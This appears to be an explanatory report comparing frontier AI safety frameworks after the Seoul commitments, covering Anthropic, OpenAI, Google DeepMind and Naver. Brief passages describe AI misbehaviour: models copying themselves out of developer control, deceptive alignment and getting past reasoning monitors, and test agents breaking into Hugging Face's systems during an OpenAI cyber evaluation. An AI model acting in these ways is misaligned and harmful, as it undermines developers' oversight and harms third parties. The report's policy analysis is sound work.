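# Frontier Safety Frameworks of the Smaller Seoul Summit Signatories

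## What the Seoul commitments asked for and who signed them

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, are voluntary promises by AI developers about severe risks from their most advanced models. Sixteen companies and institutes made them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, which the United Kingdom and South Korea hosted together. Four more companies joined in February 2025. The promise easiest for outsiders to check was that each signatory would publish a safety framework before the next summit, the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. A safety framework sets out a developer's own rules for testing its models for severe risks and acting on the results.

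METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had already proposed such documents in 2023, and the first company piloted one that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The British government had also asked leading developers for their safety policies before its own summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* described nine practices that a policy might cover. Anthropic and OpenAI already had frameworks when they signed in Seoul, so they were mostly promising to continue what they were doing. Companies like Naver, which runs a search engine, and Cohere, which sells business software, had to write a new kind of document in under nine months.

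### Three outcomes, eight paragraphs

The full text is about two pages long in the copy kept by AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). It has three "outcomes" (managing risk, being accountable, being transparent) and eight numbered paragraphs, five of which fall under the first outcome.

The signatories agreed in paragraph I to assess the risks of their models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment should cover what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work.

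In Paragraph II, the core of the commitments, the companies agreed to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to check whether a model has crossed them or is getting close. They also agreed to explain how they chose the thresholds, to give specific examples of intolerable situations, and to take advice from trusted outsiders, including their home governments where appropriate. They can choose whether to base a threshold on a model's abilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting of use. In a footnote, the signatories accepted that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". A threshold worded only as "serious cyber risk" would probably fail to meet this requirement, since nobody could tell when a model had reached it.

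Paragraph III covers mitigations, the safeguards that keep risk under the threshold. Its two examples are changing how a system behaves and securing unreleased model weights (the trained parameters that make up the model).

The promise that drew the most attention is in paragraph IV. A company continues developing and deploying a model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below its thresholds, and in the extreme case it undertakes "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". British officials put this promise near the top of the UK government's same-day press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). In the same release, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio singled it out for welcome and added that regulation would have to accompany it. The rule is strict on paper because it covers development as well as release,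 but each company picks its own threshold, runs its own assessment and decides whether the mitigations are good enough, so a firm that sets its threshold high enough will never have to stop developing or deploying a model.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which several of the leading developers belong, also described paragraph IV somewhat more loosely than the original text. In its issue brief *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, the Forum writes that a company without effective safeguards commits to "appropriate action such as restricting further development and public deployment" until it has them. It nonetheless calls this a key requirement of the commitments.

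Paragraph V commits the companies to keep investing in all the measures above. The accountability outcome consists only of paragraph VI, in which signatories promise to follow paragraphs I to V, keep their internal governance under review, and assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources. It does not mention a board, an auditor or a named officer.

The last two paragraphs cover transparency. In paragraph VII, the companies promised to tell the public how they are carrying out the other commitments, except for details that would increase risk or give away commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share those details with trusted parties such as their home governments. In paragraph VIII, they agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the models, the framework and the company's adherence to it. The words "if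 at all" mean that a company could keep this promise by stating that it involves no outsiders.

The framework was the only commitment with a deadline. The signatories also affirmed existing good practices outside the numbered paragraphs, including red-teaming (paying people to attack a model to find its weaknesses), protection against insider threats, and public reporting of what a model can and cannot do.

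### The parts of a safety framework

Most frameworks consist of rules of the form "if a model can do this, then we will do that". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these rules "if-then commitments". The following example uses an invented company to show how the parts of a framework work together.

Larkfield sells a general-purpose language model to banks and hospitals. Its staff begin with a *threat model*, an account of how the model could contribute to a disaster. In this one, a small criminal group with little technical skill uses the model to shut down a regional power grid. From this they derive a *capability threshold*, the level of ability at which the scenario becomes realistic. Here, the model would have to be able to break into a defended industrial network with hardly any human help. The staff are concerned about *uplift*, the extra ability the group would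 gain from the model compared with the hacking tools and search engines it already has.

Larkfield runs a *dangerous-capability evaluation* before each release to check whether the model has reached that level of capability. Testers have the model try to break into fifty practice networks, and ten successful break-ins are the *trigger* that brings the framework's duties into force. The testers give the model good tools, allow it many attempts and switch off its tendency to refuse, because the test would otherwise understate what it can do. This is called *elicitation*.

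If the model reaches ten, Larkfield applies *mitigations*. Some are for deployment, such as filters on requests and identity checks on customers, and others are for security, such as tighter protection of the weights against theft. Finally, Larkfield sets a *halting condition*. It does not release the model if outside testers can still get help with an attack through the filters, and it stops training if it cannot protect the weights.

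In the Frontier Model Forum's scheme, Larkfield's threat model corresponds to paragraph I, its threshold to paragraph II, and its mitigations and halting condition to paragraphs III to V. A full framework would add a governance section for paragraphs VI to VIII. The Seoul text does not require the threshold to be ten, though. A rival that set its threshold at forty break-ins out of fifty would have complied just as well. Arguably, so would one that used a panel's opinion instead of a count, provided an outsider could tell when the panel had found a breach.

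### Sixteen signatories, then twenty

Nine of the original sixteen signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Naver and Samsung Electronics are South Korean. The technology group G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, a state-backed research centre, are from the United Arab Emirates. Cohere is Canadian, Mistral AI is French and Zhipu AI is Chinese.

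As of June 2026, the UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), recorded only one change to the list of signatories, the addition of further organisations on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them that day as the chipmaker Nvidia, the American coding start-up Magic, and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI. They joined three days before the Paris summit opened, which left them almost no time to write a framework before the deadline if they did not already have one. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) notes that seventeen other Chinese developers had taken on similar domestic commitments.

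The twenty signatories differed greatly in how close they were to the frontier. One rough measure is the computation used to train their largest models. The research group Epoch AI kept a list, current to mid-2025, of publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, about half its estimate for OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4.

| Group | Signatories | Largest run with an estimate on Epoch AI's list (operations) |
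|---|---|---|
| Leading developers | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Anthropic 1.5 × 10²⁶; OpenAI 6.4 × 10²⁵; Google 5.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Other companies with very large computing resources | Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, xAI | xAI 4.6 × 10²⁶; Meta 5.2 × 10²⁵; Nvidia 1.8 × 10²⁵; Amazon and Microsoft none |
| Smaller developers near GPT-4's scale | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI | Zhipu AI 3.6 × 10²⁵; Mistral AI 2.1 × 10²⁵; Inflection AI 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
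| Other signatories with no model on the list | 01.AI, Cohere, G42, IBM, Magic, MiniMax, Naver, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute | none |

These figures are uncertain. Epoch AI estimated many of them from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of about 2.2 on average, and it lists several of the newest Google and OpenAI models without a figure. It also identified 22 other models that it thought fell below the threshold but could not rule out. Computation is also only a proxy for ability. Still, the gaps are large compared with the errors. xAI's Grok-3 took roughly 22 times the computation of Mistral Large 2, and eleven of the twenty signatories had no models on the list, although 01.AI's Yi Lightning came just under the threshold. Company size is a poor guide to training computation. IBM and Samsung are very large companies but appear in the bottom row, while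 xAI, founded in 2023, had the largest training run.

The signatories also differ in whether they release their models' weights. Meta's Nick Clegg promoted Llama 3 as an open source model in the Seoul press release, and Najwa Aaraj of the Technology Innovation Institute described the institute as committed to open-sourcing its language models. By the time of the Paris summit, Mistral AI, xAI, Cohere, G42, IBM, Nvidia, Google, Microsoft, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI had also released the weights of at least some models, while Anthropic and Magic kept theirs private. Once anyone can download a model, its developer can no longer filter requests or withdraw access, so it has to make its decision about thresholds before release. The signatories promised to secure "unreleased" weights but made no promise specific to releasing them.

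### What the text leaves open

The signatories defined "frontier" AI in a footnote as highly capable general-purpose AI that can "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", and said that every mention of a model in the commitments refers only to frontier models. This definition is relative and sets no measurable threshold. As the best models improve, older ones stop counting as frontier models, even if they have become no safer. OpenAI applied a similar notion in 2025 when it declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that the model was "not a frontier model"; OpenAI's reasoning models were stronger on many tests (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

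A strict reading of the footnote may leave smaller signatories such as Naver or G42 with no models to which paragraphs I to V apply. Every signatory probably still owed a framework, though its duties might not take effect until the company's models caught up with the leaders'. The British government announced that the companies "will each publish safety frameworks" and made no exception for those behind the leaders. That is hard to reconcile with the argument that a company with no frontier model has nothing to demonstrate and so owes no framework.

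The commitments do not define "severe risks". The closest thing to a definition came a day later, in a ministerial statement by 27 countries and the European Union. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, its examples were AI helping malicious actors to acquire chemical or biological weapons and AI's ability to evade human oversight. The governments also hoped to develop shared risk thresholds before the French summit. But the companies had not signed the ministers' statement, and some of them emphasized other concerns. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, welcomed a growing focus on "the most pressing concerns" in the Seoul press release, and listed misinformation, data security, bias and keeping humans in the loop.

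The commitments also set no minimum content beyond their own paragraphs. They don't list risks that every framework must cover, prescribe a particular test or specify a length. *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, summarised current thinking on how to write a framework, but it is dated 5 February 2025, only five days before the summit. When Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) later graded the twelve frameworks then in existence, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, they had to use their own 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

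Finally, the signatories accepted no penalty for breaking the commitments and no body to rule on whether they had. The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit, graded the sixteen original signatories on its own initiative within days of the Paris summit and gave none of them more than a B-minus, but its grades are not binding. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of violating the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without the promised safety information. Google replied that it was keeping them, and neither side had anywhere to take the dispute.

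The host government did not fill the gap. In January 2025 it told UK Parliament (2025) that it intended to build binding requirements on top of the voluntary ones, but only for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", which would exclude most of the twenty signatories. That July, the minister Feryal Clark was asked how the government was ensuring that signatories kept their commitments. She said it expected them to "stand by their agreements" and that the AI Security Institute was in discussions with all major developers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Westminster Brief records that in May 2026 a parliamentarian was still asking one of Clark's successors, Kanishka Narayan, about "the current reliance on voluntary commitments".

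## The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had a safety framework in force when the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) was at version 2.0, which took effect on 15 October 2024. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) dated from 18 December 2023. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) was also at version 2.0, which on 4 February 2025 replaced the first version that Google DeepMind had issued on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul commitments.

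METR's side-by-side collection of these texts, from March 2025, seems to quote a later Anthropic policy than version 2.0. It lists two Anthropic thresholds, labelled CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), while version 2.0 has a single CBRN threshold and no such labels. According to Anthropic's list of revisions, version 2.1 added a second CBRN threshold, for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. That version took effect on 31 March 2025, seven weeks after the summit opened, so it is the wrong text for judging what a smaller signatory could have copied by the deadline.

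All three companies wrote if-then rules but used different terms. Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Its models were all at ASL-2 in October 2024, and the company would have to move to the stricter ASL-3 if a model crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI scored models as low, medium, high or critical in four risk categories, both before and after mitigations. Google DeepMind set "Critical Capability Levels" and planned tests with a lower "alert threshold" to warn it before a model reached one of those levels.

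### Biological weapons

Anthropic set its threshold at a model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them. Under the method in Anthropic's appendix, assessors imagine attackers who have funding and up to a year but no specialised expertise, and ask how much more they could achieve with full access to the model than with the online resources available in 2023. The company conceded that this comparison is hard to make in practice. It also kept a confidential list of specific abilities of concern, which it planned to share with bodies such as government AI safety institutes.

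OpenAI's nearest equivalent was the "high" level. A model reached it if it gave "meaningfully improved assistance" that enabled anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, to create a CBRN threat, or if it enabled an expert to develop a new type of threat. A model reached "critical" if it could help an expert develop an agent as dangerous as those in the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's top class, help anyone, trained or not, create a known threat, or run the whole engineering and synthesis process through connected equipment without a human.

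A model crossed Google DeepMind's one-sentence threshold if it could "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols" (laboratory procedures with both peaceful and harmful uses) and so substantially increase that actor's ability to cause mass casualties.

These descriptions are similar. Each is about uplift for people who could not build such a weapon alone, and each uses a word like "significantly" or "substantial" without quantifying it. The baselines differ more. Anthropic compared a model with the resources of 2023, and Google DeepMind with an attacker who uses no generative AI at all. OpenAI named textbooks and search engines as examples of existing resources but gave no date. If a freely downloadable model can already guide a biology student through most of the work, a new model that is only equally good would cross the threshold by Anthropic's and Google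 DeepMind's baselines, but by OpenAI's it might count as no improvement on what already exists. This matters a good deal for the smaller signatories because their models usually arrive after the leaders' models.

The three companies also planned their tests differently. Anthropic began with a quick preliminary check. A full assessment was due once a model had four times the "effective compute" (a measure that combines training computation with better algorithms) of the last fully assessed model, or once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Testers had to use versions without safety training, because a thief or a determined user might get around that training. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. The first version of its framework had fixed the tests in advance, but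 Anthropic stopped doing this because its best tests changed often and a fixed set might miss new risks.

OpenAI promised to test models before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. It also promised to fine-tune them for the misuse being tested, so that testers would see the worst case. In one of the sample tests it published, biologists with doctorates write instructions for developing a biological agent, using either a search engine alone or a search engine and GPT, and the testers compare success rates. In another, participants look for DNA suppliers that do not screen their orders. Every result was a placeholder such as "X%", and OpenAI marked the whole scorecard as illustrative. The samples showed what kind of evidence OpenAI had in mind, but not how large an improvement would move a model from low to medium risk.

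Google disclosed the least about testing. It planned to evaluate its most powerful models "regularly" and to give them suitable tools during tests, but it published neither the tests nor the alert thresholds. None of the three companies therefore had a public trigger for biological weapons as specific as ten break-ins out of fifty.

If a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic required its ASL-3 safeguards. For deployment, attack testing had to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to consistently extract seriously helpful information, and the company had to find and fix successful attacks quickly. For security, it had to protect the weights against criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and most insiders, though not against a state that specifically targeted the company. It expected security to occupy roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its employees. In a footnote that is probably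 the most demanding line in the document for developers of open-weight models, Anthropic added that passing the deployment tests might be "difficult or impossible" for a model with public weights, because users could easily strip out the safeguards.

OpenAI required mitigations that brought the model's score back to medium before deployment. Refusals, removing dangerous training data and limiting access to trusted users could all contribute. The company also had to harden its security by the time a model's score reached high. Google DeepMind required a *safety case*, a written argument, open to assessment, that the company had reduced the risk to an appropriate level. It recommended security at level 2 of the research organisation RAND's five-level scale, because attackers with few resources were unlikely to be able to steal the weights.

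The largest differences concern what happens when the safeguards are not ready. Anthropic set out a sequence:

1. It would look for interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking certain answers or substituting a weaker model in the dangerous field.
2. If those were inadequate, it would withdraw the model from use and replace it with one below the threshold.
3. If it could not secure the weights, it would delete them.
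4. It would pause the training of any model of equal or greater capability until ASL-3 security was in place.

Anthropic expected to need the harsher steps rarely.

OpenAI could keep developing a model that still scored high after mitigations, but would not deploy it. If the model still scored critical, development had to stop too, except for work that made the model safer. Google DeepMind also made general release conditional on an adequate safety case, but it defined general release as public deployment without significant restrictions on users or uses, so the rule did not cover limited releases. Google's only statement about stopping altogether was that its response "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold".

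### Cyberattack, AI research and the security of weights

| | Anthropic, version 2.0 | OpenAI, Beta | Google DeepMind, version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | No threshold, only continuing assessment | High: the model finds and develops valuable exploits against well-defended targets without human help | The model drastically cuts the cost of complete attacks on poorly defended organisations, or cuts the cost of high-impact attacks at least tenfold |
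| Automated AI research | The model does the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically speeds up AI scaling | High: the model completes open-ended research tasks that are a significant step towards self-improvement. Critical: it does AI research with full autonomy | The model substantially speeds up AI progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate, or fully automates AI research at a competitive cost |
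| Security of weights | ASL-3 for CBRN weapons, and at least ASL-3 for AI research | Stronger controls by the time any category reaches high, with the details left to the security team | RAND level 2 for CBRN weapons and cyberattack, level 3 for faster AI research, level 4 for full automation |

The clearest gap in Anthropic's policy at that date is the lack of a cyber threshold, which leaves an empty place in its column. Anthropic listed cyber operations as a capability that needed investigation and promised to consult experts and run tests, either before or after deployment. It set no threshold because it did not yet know where to set one, and because the same abilities might help defenders enough to make stronger safeguards unnecessary. Google DeepMind also thought the benefit to defenders might have this effect, but it set thresholds anyway and used this possibility to justify a modest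 level of security. A smaller signatory that left its cyber threshold open in February 2025 had the same gap as Anthropic.

On AI research, by contrast, Anthropic was unusually exact. It estimated that the effective compute of leading models had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, the product of a factor of 4.2 from more computation, 2.8 from better algorithms and 3 from improvements after training. It defined dramatic acceleration as two years of such growth in one year, or roughly 1,000-fold (35²). As an early warning, it also set an easier checkpoint, which a model would reach if it could complete a wide range of software tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours.

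Each company left other things unfinished. Anthropic had not yet written the thresholds that would require ASL-4, the next set of safeguards. It also excluded persuasion, which it thought nobody understood well enough, while OpenAI had a full scale for it. OpenAI called its risk levels "speculative". Its critical level for autonomy covered a model that could copy itself out of the company's control, but it said little about making models trustworthy beyond requiring "dependable evidence" of alignment. Google DeepMind covered loss of control most fully, in a section on *deceptive alignment*, its term for AI systems that purposefully undermine human control. It planned to have an automated monitor read a model's written reasoning, but left the mitigation for models capable of getting past such a monitor as "future work".

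### Revisions since the Paris summit

OpenAI replaced the Beta with version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) on 15 April 2025, nine weeks after the summit. Version 2 kept thresholds for three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It dropped persuasion and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research. It also abolished the low and medium levels, which had played no practical part in OpenAI's work.

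Some of these changes loosened the rules and others tightened them. In biology, the high level now covers only models that help novices create known threats. Helping experts create new threats counts only at the critical level, and only if those threats are highly dangerous. OpenAI tightened the rules by fixing the baseline at the tools available in 2021, so a model can no longer avoid a threshold because equally dangerous models are already available. In cybersecurity, a model previously reached the critical level if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects". Version 2 is stricter because a model need only do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems". AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged the new text clearer than the old but still not much of a commitment, because OpenAI generally did not specify how sure it had to be that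 its safeguards worked. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a separate Frontier Governance Framework to cover its legal duties in California and the European Union, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

Google DeepMind has since updated its framework to versions 3.0 and 3.1. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, credits the company with extending the framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and internal use of models. OpenAI has moved in the opposite direction on persuasion.

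Anthropic has made the most revisions. In May 2025 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard by excluding all sophisticated insiders; previously it had excluded only those working for a state. In February 2026 it rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0, and four smaller updates followed, up to version 3.4 on 8 July. Besides the thresholds, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now requires a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of public goals, which the company describes as "not hard commitments", and a series of published Risk Reports that assess the overall risk from its models and explain whether the benefits justify it.

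Anthropic's thresholds now appear in a table that separates the mitigations it plans to adopt regardless of what its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry. In some rows the two are nearly the same. For a model that could help people with a basic technical background build known biological weapons, Anthropic commits to maintaining its ASL-3 protections and expects to meet the industry recommendation as well. The two differ more for a model that could replace one of the few hundred specialists able to design new weapons with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic recommends that developers of such models reach security of roughly RAND level 4, while it plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use. It also suggests that whoever decides which developers must produce safety analyses should try to avoid burdening smaller ones unnecessarily.

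### The pledges to pause

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" their pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approached a dangerous level. Members of its review panel called this a "moving goalpost". The companies' documents support the institute's finding for Anthropic, but the evidence for OpenAI is more mixed, and Google DeepMind had promised little to begin with.

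In October 2024, Anthropic wrote that it would pause training if it lacked the required security. But in its current policy, it says it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally, though it makes further commitments that depend on what its competitors do. After readers asked about version 3.0, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, a freedom any company has without writing it down.

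Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to society depends on all developers together, so if one stops while the others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful company loses its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. This argument has some merit but does not fully explain the change, because Version 2.0 already made an exception for reckless competitors. Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic has now made this conditional exception the starting point, while acknowledging that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

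OpenAI had no such exception in the Beta and added one in version 2. If another developer releases a model with high or critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. OpenAI reasons, much as Anthropic does, that its safeguards can do less to reduce the total danger once such a model is available elsewhere. But version 2 also has a blunter rule about stopping, under which OpenAI must "halt further development" when a model reaches critical capability, until it has specified safeguards that would meet a critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard, so it also controls when the halt ends.

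The rule was first tested in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. Shortly before, agents running one of its cybersecurity tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes what the company did next. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and continued with smaller ones. It also required stronger isolation of its research systems, and monitoring that used about a fifth as much computation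 as the work it monitored.

OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August. It confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, that the model was at the critical level, and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI released the model two days later, along with its *Safety overview* (2026).

This episode is evidence that OpenAI's pledge is not empty, because the company slowed down without waiting for its rivals, at a real disadvantage to itself. But the pause was partial, the Hugging Face break-in caused it at least as much as the threshold did, and OpenAI alone decided when the safeguards were good enough. In version 2, the company had expected to update the framework before any model reached the critical level. On 18 August, when Astra was already close to that level, OpenAI wrote that the update was still to come.

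The Future of Life Institute urges Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding" on pausing. The company had promised little on pausing in version 2.0 of its framework, which said only that a response plan "may involve" a halt to development. Google also warned at that time that its adoption of the whole framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar rules, reasoning that certain mitigations have much less value to society unless everyone applies them. It made this argument two months before OpenAI added its exception and a year before Anthropic's rewrite.

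All three companies have since expressed support for a pause in some form, but only if several developers in several countries stop together on terms that each can verify. The Future of Life Institute points out that none has offered to pause first, and that the proposals do not specify what would trigger or end a pause. In early 2025, a smaller signatory's framework with no firm promise to stop training was weaker than Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules, though hardly weaker than Google DeepMind's. By December 2026, a small developer that had adopted Anthropic's October 2024 policy word for word would have a firmer duty to pause than Anthropic has.

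## Naver: from loss of control to the safety of services

Naver runs South Korea's leading search engine and trains its own family of language models, HyperCLOVA X. It published its AI Safety Framework on 17 June 2024, four weeks after the Seoul summit and almost eight months before the deadline. At the summit, its founder, Lee Hae-jin, had promised safety guidelines for June, according to Asiae's *Naver's Lee Hae-jin "AI Safety Guidelines to be Released in June"*. Asiae's *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework... Targeting Global Market with Safe AI* notes that nobody in South Korea had attempted such a framework before. Naver's framework looks little like those that Anthropic and OpenAI had already published.

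Naver (2024) posted an English version on its blog on 7 August 2024, which is the safest text to quote. Naver (2024) now also offers a PDF as the 2024 framework. Its cover gives the original date but names the company's AI Safety Center as manager, and that center did not exist until March 2026, so Naver has edited at least the cover since. The PDF also ends with a section called "Looking Ahead" that is missing from the blog text. This section is probably not a late addition, because it largely repeats plans Naver announced in June 2024, such as developing "sovereign AI" (models suited to a country's own language and culture) with foreign partners. The rules are nearly identical in the two texts.

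### The risk assessment scale

Naver divided the dangers of AI into loss of control and misuse, with a separate tool for each. It defined loss of control as AI systems "causing severe disempowerment of the human species", and addressed it with a risk assessment scale that is in effect a schedule for reviewing systems. "Frontier" systems, those with the highest capabilities that exist now or will exist within a few years, get a review every three months, or sooner if their performance rises sixfold. "Hyper-scale" systems, the next type down, have no evaluation cycle. For "future" systems, Naver would decide on a schedule once their capabilities were clearer.

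Naver worded the sixfold rule in several ways. In the blog's table, an early review is due when performance "increases by 6x", and in the text beneath it when performance "is seen to have increased six times". In the announcement of 17 June, Naver wrote of capabilities that "increase rapidly by more than six times". The unit is a bigger problem, because Naver named no test, and a model that scores 20 per cent on a test can never score six times higher. Nor did Naver specify whether the comparison starts from the last review or from some earlier model. It did suggest using computing as a proxy, since performance usually grows with a system's size and so "the amount of computing can serve as an indicator". On that reading, if Naver had last reviewed a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, it would owe an early review for a successor trained with 6 × 10²⁴.

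Anthropic's fourfold rule and OpenAI's twofold rule would have applied sooner than Naver's sixfold rule. But Naver's calendar was stricter, with an interval of three months to Anthropic's six, and the quarterly date would usually arrive before a sixfold rise.

Naver did not describe what its staff would do in a review. The stated purpose is to see whether loss-of-control risks "are positively correlated with the advancement of AI systems". Reviewers would need to measure the risk on several models of increasing ability, but Naver proposed no measure. They might test whether a model tries to copy itself to another server or hides its actions from a supervisor, but the framework requires neither test. Naver also wrote that it looks for "signs of alarm", but it gave no example of one and did not commit to any action if it found one. It is as if the invented company Larkfield had set the dates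 of its evaluation but left out the fifty practice networks, the ten break-ins and everything that follows them.

It is also unclear whether any of Naver's own models qualified for review. "Looking Ahead" describes Naver as the third company in the world to build a "hyperscale" sovereign language model, and hyper-scale systems have no evaluation cycle. The June announcement, however, defines frontier systems as those that "perform at the highest level", which could mean the best in the world or the best that Naver has. If it means Naver's best, about eight quarterly reviews should have taken place before Naver replaced the framework in July 2026.

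Naver does not appear to have published any results from applying its safety framework. It did publicise the framework itself, for instance at a United Nations event in December 2024, describing it as a way to "systematically identify, evaluate, and address" risks. Results may be in an annual report or a technical paper on HyperCLOVA X, but if so the company has given them little publicity.

### The misuse matrix

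The second tool, the risk assessment matrix, is more concrete. Naver's main example of misuse is the development of biochemical weapons. Staff ask whether a system has a general or a special purpose, and whether its need for safety guardrails is low or high. The answers place it in one of four cells:

| | Low need for guardrails | High need for guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| **General purpose** | Low risk: deploy, then monitor | Risk identified: withhold deployment until further safety measures are in place |
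| **Special purpose** | Risk identified: open to authorised users only | High risk: do not deploy |

Suppose Naver trains a general chatbot that is good at biochemistry. If its knowledge stops at textbook level, the need for guardrails is low, so Naver releases it and monitors how people use it. If it can talk a student through making a nerve agent, the need is high, and Naver withholds it until filters or retraining prevent it from giving those answers.

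Suppose Naver builds the model as a laboratory tool for designing enzymes. If the need for guardrails is low, only authorised users get access. Naver gave a similar example in its June announcement, saying that systems for developing biochemical materials would be open only to people "with specific qualifications". If the tool could also design new toxins so readily that checking customers' credentials would not be enough, it would belong in the last cell, and Naver would not deploy it.

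That last cell is less firm than it looks. Naver described the combination as one that may arise "in theory", and a few lines later wrote that where guardrails are necessary it would deploy "only when risks are sufficiently mitigated". In the announcement, Naver delays any system that needs extensive safety measures until its risks have fallen, "regardless of their intended use". The toxin designer is therefore either banned or only delayed, depending on which passage applies.

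Each step of the example also assumed that someone had already judged the need for guardrails to be low or high. Naver left this judgement to "different teams", who would "calculate the probability of risks", but gave no method for the calculation. Two teams could therefore read the same answers about nerve agents and put the chatbot in different cells while both following the framework. Anthropic and OpenAI were vague about how much help is too much, but they described the person receiving it as someone with basic training in science.

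The tests that Naver did name concern other problems. It tests HyperCLOVA X with the datasets SQuARe, KoSBi and KoBBQ, which cover social bias and sensitive questions in Korean. In April 2024 it held a red-teaming challenge in which participants tried to provoke harmful answers in seven areas, including cyberattacks, but finding such answers does not measure how much a model would help a real attacker.

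Naver also left out measures to secure model weights, one of the two example mitigations in paragraph III of the Seoul commitments. This weakens the matrix, because someone who stole a copy of the enzyme tool could use it without authorisation.

Naver did commit to withholding deployment. In the blog text, it wrote that it should deploy systems only if the safeguards "have proven effective in mitigating risks", which rightly requires Naver to show that the safeguards work first. Google DeepMind's safety-case rule for general release is much the same, though Naver did not ask for a written argument. Naver did not promise to stop developing a model, although paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments covers development as well as deployment.

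### Version 2.0

Version 2.0 of Naver's framework is dated 7 July 2026, and Naver now calls the 2024 version "Beta" (Naver, 2026). Under the new version, Naver reviews services instead of models. A service could be, for example, a shopping assistant that may run on several models. The framework starts from those who might be harmed: users, other members of society, and what Naver calls the "AI service ecosystem". It pairs each of these with three protected values (life and physical safety, economic value, and freedom from unjust discrimination), which gives nine categories of risk. Naver gives no examples for any of them.

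A new impact matrix then determines the safety measures:

| | High impact | Low impact |
|---|---|---|
| **Special domain** | High risk: impact assessment before launch, safety evaluations afterwards | Notable risk: safety measures in advance, suited to the service |
| **General domain** | Broad scope of use, notable risk: safety measures in advance, suited to the service | Narrow scope of use, low risk: basic safety measures, then response and improvement after launch |

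The "special domain", which used to concern special abilities such as biochemistry, now consists of the areas in which Korean law recognises "high-impact" AI. In the general domain, Naver treats a broad scope of use as a sign of high impact, on the grounds that a service's effects may change as it expands.

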